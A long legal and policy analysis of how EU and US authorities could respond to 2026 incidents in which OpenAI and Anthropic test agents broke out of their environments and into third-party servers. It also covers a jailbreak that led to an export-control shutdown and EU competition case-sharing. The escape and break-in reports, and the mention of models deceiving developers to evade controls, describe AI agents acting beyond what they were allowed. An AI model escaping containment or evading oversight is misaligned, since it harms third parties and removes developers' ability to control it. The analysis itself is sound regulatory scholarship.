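The European Commission first used its new powers within weeks of getting them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had sent information requests to selected developers of the most advanced models, without naming them. On 9 October the Commission convened its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that Commission vice-president Henna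 Virkkunen told the panel the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing their answers.

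| Question | Confirmed by the Commission | Reported from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI and Anthropic receive requests? | Yes, and both have replied | The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient |
| What did the Commission ask? | It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring | It asked the two companies for details of the break-ins and whether they affected organisations in the EU |
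| Is there a formal investigation? | Not yet | It could open in December 2026 or slip to January |
| Has either company broken the Act? | No finding | The incidents could count as a failure to assess risk |

The reported details are plausible, but Euronews and Bloomberg did not name their sources. A formal investigation would not mean the Commission had found a breach.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

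The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). If a model escapes but does no measurable damage, the incident is hard to fit into any of these categories.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. OpenAI told the AI Office about that attack. It also filed a report about the wiki, although nobody has shown that the agents stole or damaged anything there. The law requires prompt reporting, but the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived.

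OpenAI had not filed a formal report about the RubyGems incident when Euractiv asked in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI reported the wiki incident, which caused no known damage, but not the one that had closed a site to new users for four days. The Code of Practice fills part of the gap by giving signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach.

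A company also has to notice an incident before reporting it. The Next Web pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office detected the takeover of the wiki. The head of a watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that American reporting laws would not have covered the takeover.

### The exclusion for research and testing

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exclusions that a developer could use in its defence. Article 2(6) excludes AI whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that a company carries out before it puts a model on the market.

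Article 2(6) is the weaker defence. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a study from the safety lab Apollo Research, Matteo Pistillo argues that it covers only AI that a company builds for science and uses for nothing else. The Act's preamble treats research aimed at a product separately. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows the criteria of scale and purpose from EU chemicals law. On this test, scientific research takes place on a laboratory scale under controlled conditions and does not aim to develop a product.

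A small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception would probably meet that standard. A hacking test on a general-purpose model that a company sells or may sell probably would not. A test that reached the open internet was also not under controlled conditions.

Article 2(8) gives the companies a much better argument. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his comments and the opposing view of an unnamed Commission official, who said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission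 compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison does not show that this Act gives the Commission the power to act, though it explains why the public would want a regulator to do so. The duties for models depend on "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company does not supply its model to anyone when the model breaks into a server. If effects in the EU were enough, the definition would be almost redundant.

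### Testing in real-world conditions

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission because the incident involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. That describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients, and neither company planned to test its models on third parties' computers.

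Anthropic's case is somewhat closer to the definition because its tests ran on the live internet from the start. The Commission could argue that a company should not benefit from its own mistake about where it was running a test. OpenAI could reply that it had built an isolated environment and that the models had broken out of it.

Winning this point would only remove the exclusion. The Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the model and that the company had breached a duty. The Act's detailed rules on real-world tests would not help, because they concern high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, rather than general-purpose models.

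### Failed risk assessment as the breach

The Commission has a better route if it treats the failure to assess risk, rather than the escape itself, as the breach. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. If a company had a covered model and never properly assessed what would happen if a test environment failed, it broke the Act before anything escaped. The break-in would then be evidence of the breach. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as such a failure even though the Act exempts research.

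The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. The Act's preamble partly supports this broad view, because it calls for action throughout a model's lifecycle and for reports when a model's development causes a serious incident.

The duties attach to particular models, so OpenAI can argue that it owed no duty for a research model that it never released, however badly it managed the test. The Commission has two answers, but both depend on facts that the information requests may bring out.

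The first concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack alongside the unreleased model. Article 2(8) excludes only testing done before a model goes on the market. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU when the test began, the exclusion does not cover that model's part in the attack.

The Commission could also cite its 2025 guidelines, which treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the research model shared its pre-training with a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, OpenAI's duties for that model would extend to the research model. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and they would not extend those duties to a model that OpenAI had pre-trained separately.

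The Commission would also have to show that the assessment was inadequate, since the Act does not require a provider to prevent every incident. The dates would matter because a company could say it did not foresee its first escape. But OpenAI has told California that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. After the first few, a risk assessment that relied on the test environment to contain the agents would have been hard to justify.

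If the Commission proves a breach, it still needs a remedy that prevents another escape. Recalling a model from the market would do nothing about one that is still in the laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can shut down one model and continue with another. He suggested measures such as restricting internet access until the company has solved the safety problem. Such measures would address the conduct directly and also apply to the company's next model.

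### What other European laws would reach

An enforcer that cannot use the AI Act could turn to other laws that cover parts of the same events, but most of them do not help prevent a model from escaping.

| Law | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection (GDPR) | Personal data that the agents saw or copied | Break-ins that involve no personal data |
| Cybersecurity law | Weak defences at organisations in important sectors | Most of what a developer does with its models |
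| Criminal law on computer intrusion | Deliberate unauthorised access, by any model or tool | Accidents |
| Consumer law | False claims to the public about testing and safety | Harm to other companies, and tests that a firm never describes |

If an agent gains access to personal data, the GDPR generally requires the organisation that controls the data to notify its regulator within 72 hours. In the Hugging Face case, that organisation would be the victim. OpenAI could also become responsible if its agents copied personal data into its own systems, and it would struggle to show a legal ground for having it. A regulator could then order OpenAI to delete the data and fine it. But the fine would punish only the handling of the data, and the GDPR would not cover an attack that damaged a network without exposing anyone's personal data.

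The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, also deals mostly with potential victims. It requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing to secure their networks and report significant incidents. The listed activities don't include developing AI models, but they do include operating a search engine, so OpenAI may be covered because of ChatGPT. Covered firms must limit the effect of incidents on other services, and a regulator could try to apply that requirement to a leaking test environment. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and devices sold in the EU, so, like the AI Act, it is difficult to apply to unreleased models.

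A 2013 EU directive requires every member state except Denmark to make unauthorised access to computer systems a crime, whether or not the tool used is on the market. But the directive covers only people who act deliberately, and the engineers at both companies thought their models were confined. A company can be liable if poor supervision allowed a person under its authority to commit the offence for its benefit, but an AI agent is not a person.

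A prosecutor would have a stronger case against a company that kept running the same tests after repeated escapes. In countries such as Germany, knowingly accepting a likely result can count as intent. Even then, the prosecutor would have to find an individual who understood the danger and let the test go ahead. The threat of prison might make managers more careful, but criminal courts are poorly suited to designing safer tests.

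Consumer law could apply to a company that told European customers it tested its models securely when it did not. As in California's case, the authority might struggle to show that consumers cared, and if a firm made no public claims about its testing, the authority would have no statement to challenge.

Victims can also sue for damages, though the EU's new Product Liability Directive will not help them much. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a business would have to rely on ordinary national negligence rules. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that manufacturers can also argue that a product left their control against their will.

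### Models used only inside the company

A developer can finish testing a model and then keep it for its own staff, for example to write code or help build the next model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Such a model is no longer being tested, so Article 2(8) fits it badly, but the company has not sold it either. The AI Act does not state whether it applies to models used this way.

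Pistillo argues that the Act can apply to a model that a company uses internally. A company usually connects a model to other software before its staff use it, and the combination is an AI system. Under the Act, a provider puts a system into service when it supplies it "for own use in the Union". According to the preamble, when a provider puts its own model into a system that it has put into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties in Article 55 would then apply to the model.

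The argument against applying the Act to models used only inside a company relies on the main text, which covers models only when a provider places them on the market. The preamble also exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Pistillo's reading seems better for the most capable models, because otherwise the Act would regulate a weaker model that the public can use but not a stronger one used only internally. However, no court has ruled on the question, and a preamble can guide the reading of a law but cannot add duties to it.

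Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act can miss a model that is used only outside the Union but causes harm inside it. Suppose a Californian developer gives a new coding agent to engineers in San Francisco and Dublin. The Dublin engineers are using it in the Union, so the developer would have to assess its risks under Article 55. That argument no longer applies if the developer switches off access in Dublin. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the Union, which might include code that the agent writes for the Irish office. But the developer could keep that code out of the Union too, and the agent could still break into a server in Frankfurt.

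The other European laws would apply only after such a break-in, and only if it exposed personal data, harmed a protected sector or involved a deliberate act. None of them would require the developer to examine the agent's dangers before giving it to staff. The Commission cannot order a company to withdraw an agent that was never on the market, and it cannot demand other safeguards without a duty under the Act. California's SB 53, by contrast, explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

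## Overseeing frontier models in the United States without a federal statute

California's SB 53 is one of three state laws written for developers of frontier models. The other two, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, so when the Trump administration decided in June 2026 that two of Anthropic's models threatened national security, it had no law on dangerous models to use and used export controls instead.

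### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 basic calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They may not mislead the public about these risks, and they must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

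California lets each company decide most of what its framework says, so a company that promises little is less likely to violate it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. An attorney general who took up such a complaint would have to argue about the meaning of a document the defendant wrote.

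Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the most likely ground for a report is that a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so California would probably have had to prove that kind of deception.

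New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Later violations can cost up to $3 million. The attorney general can sue, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The legislature had also wanted to ban the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban.

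Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It resembles the other two laws, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. No other state requires this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could matter more than the penalties, because an auditor can find out sooner than a regulator that a company has ignored its framework. California's attorney general, for example, will usually find out only after an incident or from an employee, whom SB 53 protects against retaliation.

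SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's full duties. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual revenue. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the state has no power to delay a model's release.

No attorney general has publicly brought a case under any of the three laws. California relied on older, general laws when it sued OpenAI in November, and New York and Illinois cannot enforce their frontier-model laws before January 2027.

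### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. That skill helps defenders find flaws in their software, but it also helps attackers exploit them. The announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency to decide which models have hacking skills advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. Developers could then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government would help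 choose those partners.

Trump's stated reasons were that AI strengthens the country but creates new security problems, and that he would not stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also lists protecting critical infrastructure and keeping America's lead in AI as aims.

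The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. This disclaimer was legally prudent because a president cannot create a licensing system by order alone. The legal journal Just Security argued that the courts would quickly stop any permit process without a plausible statutory basis.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that under the voluntary design, the government could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short. The order's focus on hacking is another limitation. Its pre-release review also would not have helped with the research model that attacked Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI never released that model.

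### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a version for general use, Fable 5, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department told it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone.

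Commerce gave no specific reasons in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the warning apparently came from Amazon. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, someone had used the technique to find a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release by the leading companies.

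The argument for the government's action is that officials cannot wait for a full inquiry if they believe hostile states could exploit a flaw in a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Neither the executive order nor any state law would have let them stop access that evening. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) is harshly critical, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it.

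Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to how Commerce had acted.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

The letter's legal basis was uncertain. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" notice, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted access for all foreigners and did not explain which military uses concerned it. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

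Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In the past, the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not a release.

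Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using it. The essay calls Commerce's possible answer weak, because the rules do not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

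The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more generous, calling the legal authority "plausible". He wrote that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needed them to develop a controlled item, such as a weapon. That theory might justify blocking certain answers, but Commerce had restricted the models themselves.

The Commerce Department would have been in a stronger position if it had kept a Biden-era rule that put the weights of advanced models on the export-control list. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation.

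Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The next company to receive such a letter may therefore face the same unanswered questions.

### The return of Fable and the limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

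On 30 June Commerce withdrew its letter to Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had meanwhile updated its safeguards and promised to cooperate more closely with the government on testing before release (*Redeploying Fable 5*). Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI got the government's go-ahead for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

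The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls effectively turned a voluntary system into licensing, because every developer now knew what could happen if it refused a request. The evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI described the government's approach as a request, and it may have had commercial reasons to please the government. But its announcement came exactly two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and the government then decided when the wider launch could go ahead. If a company needs the government's agreement before it can sell a product, the system works much like licensing, regardless of the order's wording.

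### A framework that only the companies have seen

The administration says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but it has not published it. Only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

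Officials have a reason to keep some of the framework secret, because a published test of hacking skills could help a developer train a model to stay just below the threshold. This risk does not explain why they cannot publish the procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a general threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

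Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework and its legal basis under freedom-of-information law in August and sued four federal bodies for them on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The administration was still refusing to release information in early November (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

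The White House has kept to this approach. On 29 September it announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry, and the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

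The government had already used its power as a customer against Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, but the company refused to allow their use in autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". CFG notes that officials had previously reserved the designation for firms linked to hostile foreign governments. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors as well as to the military.

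If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, as a customer may. It went further with the label, telling other companies that Anthropic's products were a security risk although the dispute was about how the military could use them. A federal judge in California blocked the label in March, calling it "classic First Amendment retaliation", meaning the government had punished the company for its speech.

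The dispute continued after the ruling. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another procurement law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The administration was still fighting for the designation in court in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

The case also affects how people read the June letter. Transformer found it hard to tell whether Commerce had acted on safety concerns or to hurt a company the administration disliked. Commerce may have had good grounds, but readers of the letter can't check them. It could have reduced suspicion about its motives by publishing its evidence.

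### How the American tools compare

| Tool | Speed | Legal basis | Published reasons | Right of appeal | Fit with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | Incident reports in days; penalties only after a lawsuit | Clear | Yes, in a public complaint | Full defence in court | Aimed at catastrophic risk, but SB 53 cannot stop a release |
| Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners | None needed while it is truly voluntary | No; the framework is secret | None under the order | Hacking skills, before release |
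| Export-control letter | Hours | Disputed | No specific reasons | Limited | Can stop access, but separates users by nationality |
| Supply-chain label | Fast for military contracts | Procurement law; a judge blocked one designation | Publicly argued, but a judge found retaliation | Yes, and Anthropic used it | Poor; the dispute was about terms of use |

Export controls were by far the fastest tool, and speed was their main advantage over a state lawsuit. They also left Anthropic with unusually weak protection. Congress has exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a court might consider only whether Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Companies have even less protection under the voluntary framework, because the order creates no rights they could enforce.

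The letter was also poorly matched to the risk. If a jailbreak lets someone use Fable to attack a power company, an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one, yet the directive would have let the American keep access. The directive led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, and the shutdown also cut off people who used the models to defend computer systems.

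*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that export controls work only where officials can watch physical goods at a chokepoint, which software does not have. This objection is stronger for models that anyone can download than for Fable, which Anthropic ran on computers under its control and could switch off within hours. RANE and War on the Rocks both warn that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, which US officials cannot withdraw by sending a letter to an American company.

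An American official facing a dangerous model today would still have a difficult choice. A state attorney general could enforce a published framework but would act too slowly to prevent an attack. The Commerce Department could act the same evening, but on a doubtful legal basis and without the technical findings that might persuade a judge or the public. The European Commission has a power better suited to this situation. It can restrict or recall a model on the market through a written decision that can be appealed to the EU courts, though it has not yet done so.

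Several proposals in Congress would give federal officials clearer authority. The Center for American Progress wants the president to have the power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. War on the Rocks also calls for a standing body of the kind the June order disclaimed. A temporary power would let the government act quickly, and a short deadline for giving reasons would address most of Anthropic's complaint without forcing officials to publish a working jailbreak.

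OpenAI has suggested that Congress write three state laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into federal law, displace the state versions, and strengthen the federal centre that tests frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls this plan "reverse federalism". Companies would then have one set of duties nationwide, and Illinois's audits could become a national requirement. But copying the state laws would not by itself let officials stop a release, so Commerce would still be tempted to use an export-control letter.

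## Splitting cases between authorities and avoiding double punishment

In June 2026, American officials had no clear legal way to stop Anthropic's models. European authorities more often have the opposite problem, because several of them can act on the same conduct at once. When that happens, an authority should find out who else is acting, settle who leads and consult the others. Before imposing a fine, it should check whether another authority has already punished the firm for the same facts.

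### Finding out who else is acting

Regulation 1/2003 requires a national competition authority that applies Article 102 to tell the Commission about the case before its first formal investigative step, or immediately afterwards. At least 30 days before it orders a firm to end an abuse, the authority must also send the Commission a summary of the case and the planned decision. The DMA has similar rules for national authorities that use their own competition laws against a gatekeeper.

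No equivalent system covers all the digital laws together. More than 270 EU and national bodies help to enforce them, according to *DMA Regulatory Interplays* (de Streel and Monti, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. A consumer authority in Rome may not know that a data protection authority in Dublin has asked the same firm about the same feature. The simplest way to find out may be to ask the firm, which has a reason to disclose the other inquiry because it would rather not answer the same questions twice.

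The firm may also exaggerate how far another inquiry has gone to win a delay. National courts face this risk under the DMA, because a court should not contradict a Commission decision and may have to pause its case until the Commission decides. De Streel and Monti note that gatekeepers have a clear incentive to tell a court they are already in talks with the Commission. Both want courts to be able to check such claims directly with the Commission.

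### Who leads a competition case

Under Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003, national competition authorities lose their power to apply Article 102 to a case once the Commission opens formal proceedings in it. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first but does not need its consent.

The rule depends on what counts as the same case. On 8 April 2009 the Commission opened proceedings against the telephone company Slovak Telekom, and the next day the Slovak competition authority fined the company €17.5 million. Slovak Telekom argued that the Commission's proceedings had ended the authority's power to act. In February 2021 the Court of Justice held that a national authority loses that power only if the Commission is investigating the same firm for the same conduct, in the same product and geographic market, over the same period. The Slovak authority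 had kept its power because the Commission was examining broadband, while the fine concerned telephone services and slower internet connections.

The Commission can also decide which countries its case covers. In April 2019 the Italian competition authority (AGCM) began investigating whether Amazon favoured sellers who used its delivery service. In November 2020 the Commission opened a case about the same conduct everywhere in the European Economic Area (EEA) except Italy. Amazon complained that it had to defend itself twice, but lost in both EU courts. Setari and Siragusa explain in *Competition Stories* that an Italian court later held that firms have no right to a single EU-level investigation and that different outcomes are "natural" in this system. AGCM originally fined Amazon about €1.13 billion in December 2021, while a year later the Commission accepted binding promises and imposed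 no fine.

### How the WhatsApp case moved from Rome to Brussels

AGCM acted first against Meta too. It opened its case in July 2025, over the prominent place of Meta AI in WhatsApp, and worked "in close cooperation" with the Commission, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta over abuse of dominant position*. After Meta announced its ban on rival assistants in October, AGCM (2025) widened the case on 25 November to cover the new terms and began interim measures proceedings. It ordered Meta to suspend the terms 29 days later, on 24 December, which was 22 days before the ban was due to reach assistants already on WhatsApp.

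The Commission had opened a case on 4 December and left Italy out. For more than four months, two authorities examined the same ban under the same article of the Treaty. A legal order protected rival assistants' access in Italy when the ban took full effect in January, but rivals in the other EEA countries had no similar protection until June.

Saverio Valentino, an AGCM commissioner, said that the authority would be "very happy" to close its case if the Commission extended the EU investigation to Italy. The Commission did so on 15 April 2026, the day it sent Meta its second set of objections (the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). This ended AGCM's jurisdiction, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026), and AGCM announced on 8 June that it had closed its case. The next day the Commission ordered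 Meta to restore free access throughout the EEA.

The handover left a 55-day gap between AGCM losing its power over the case on 15 April and the Commission adopting its own order. For the first four weeks, it was doubtful whether anyone could have enforced the Italian order. Meta's temporary offer of free access, which began on 13 May, covered the rest of the period. The Commission could have avoided the problem by extending its case to Italy on the day it adopted its own order.

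The original Italian complaint, about the prominence Meta gave its own assistant, may also no longer be under investigation. The Commission's announcements describe a case about rivals' access to WhatsApp and do not mention prominence. Under the *Slovak Telekom* test, AGCM would lose its power only over conduct that the Commission is investigating. If the Commission is not examining prominence, AGCM could probably open a new case about it.

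### One authority or several

AGCM had given up a case to the Commission before. In October 2020 it began investigating whether Google withheld data from rival advertising firms in Italy. The Commission then opened a wider case on Google's advertising technology that included Italy, so AGCM closed its file in October 2021. Google then faced one investigation and received one decision, a €2.95 billion fine, but this came in September 2025, almost four years after AGCM had stopped.

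The Commission and the EU governments agreed, in their statement on sharing cases, that a single authority should handle a case "as often as possible". The Commission is particularly well placed to take a case if the practice substantially affects more than three member states or raises a new competition issue. The WhatsApp ban met both conditions. Setari and Siragusa, lawyers at a firm that represents companies in such cases, argue that the Commission should normally step in early because large platforms usually introduce a practice across Europe at once.

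De Streel and Monti also criticise the duplication over WhatsApp, where both authorities had to investigate and then make sure their remedies were compatible. National remedies can also leave most Europeans without the benefit. After the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to Meta tying its virtual-reality glasses to Facebook accounts, Meta apparently offered the untied version only in Germany. CERRE lists Amazon, Apple and Google among the members that gave the paper support or input. These companies would gain from fewer investigations, although De Streel and Monti wrote in a personal capacity.

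The main argument for parallel action is speed. A national authority with one country to consider can move sooner, and the Commission can learn from the result. AGCM issued its WhatsApp order more than five months before the Commission did, on a similar theory about early users becoming locked in. If the Commission had taken the whole case on 4 December, Italy would have lost that protection. Setari and Siragusa accept that parallel cases allow faster responses and some experimentation, but they think the loss of legal certainty is too great.

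Both arguments can be right at different stages of a case. A national authority that can issue an urgent order should not wait for the Commission, because a few months can matter in a market for AI assistants. The final decision is different, because if AGCM and the Commission had set different prices for access to WhatsApp, a start-up could have faced one fee in Milan and another in Munich for the same service.

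### When a competition authority finds a GDPR breach

Article 11(6) does not help when authorities apply different laws. The leading case on this began in February 2019, when the Bundeskartellamt banned Facebook from combining users' data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites without their free consent. It treated Facebook's terms as an abuse of dominance, partly because it found they broke the GDPR. Facebook, now Meta, objected that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

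In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may find a GDPR breach if it needs that finding to establish an abuse. It may use the finding only for its competition case and cannot impose GDPR fines. It must also respect sincere cooperation, the EU Treaty duty of authorities to consult and assist one another. The Court set out what this requires:

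1. The competition authority checks whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not contradict the ruling, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
2. It consults the data protection authorities responsible if the scope of the ruling is unclear or if one of them is still investigating. It must also consult them if nobody has investigated and it suspects a breach itself.
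3. The data protection authorities must answer within a reasonable time. They can share what they know, object, or say that they intend to take up the matter themselves, and the competition authority may then have to wait.
4. If they do not object, or do not answer within a reasonable time, the competition authority can continue.

The Bundeskartellamt contacted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities before its decision, and none objected. The Court did not define a reasonable time for a reply, so a slow answer could still delay an urgent case.

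An AI case could depend on whether a data protection regulator has already ruled on the conduct. In 2025, the Irish regulator examined Meta's use of Instagram posts to train AI models and did not prohibit it. If the Bundeskartellamt suspected that this training was an abuse of dominance, it would have to decide whether the Irish regulator had ruled the training lawful. If so, the Bundeskartellamt could not call it a GDPR breach, but could still argue that pooling so much data shut out rivals. If the Irish position was only provisional, the Bundeskartellamt would have to consult the Irish regulator before going further.

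The DMA High-Level Group reads the judgment as a reminder that EU and national authorities owe one another sincere cooperation when they enforce EU law. AGCM's consumer case about Google's consent screens shows how that can work. Before AGCM accepted Google's promises in November 2025, it coordinated with the Commission officials who enforce the DMA and consulted the Italian communications and data protection authorities. Google could then design one set of changes to comply with both consumer law and the DMA. But de Streel and Monti find it puzzling that nobody required Google to show, by testing the new screens, that users would understand them.

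### When a second penalty is lawful

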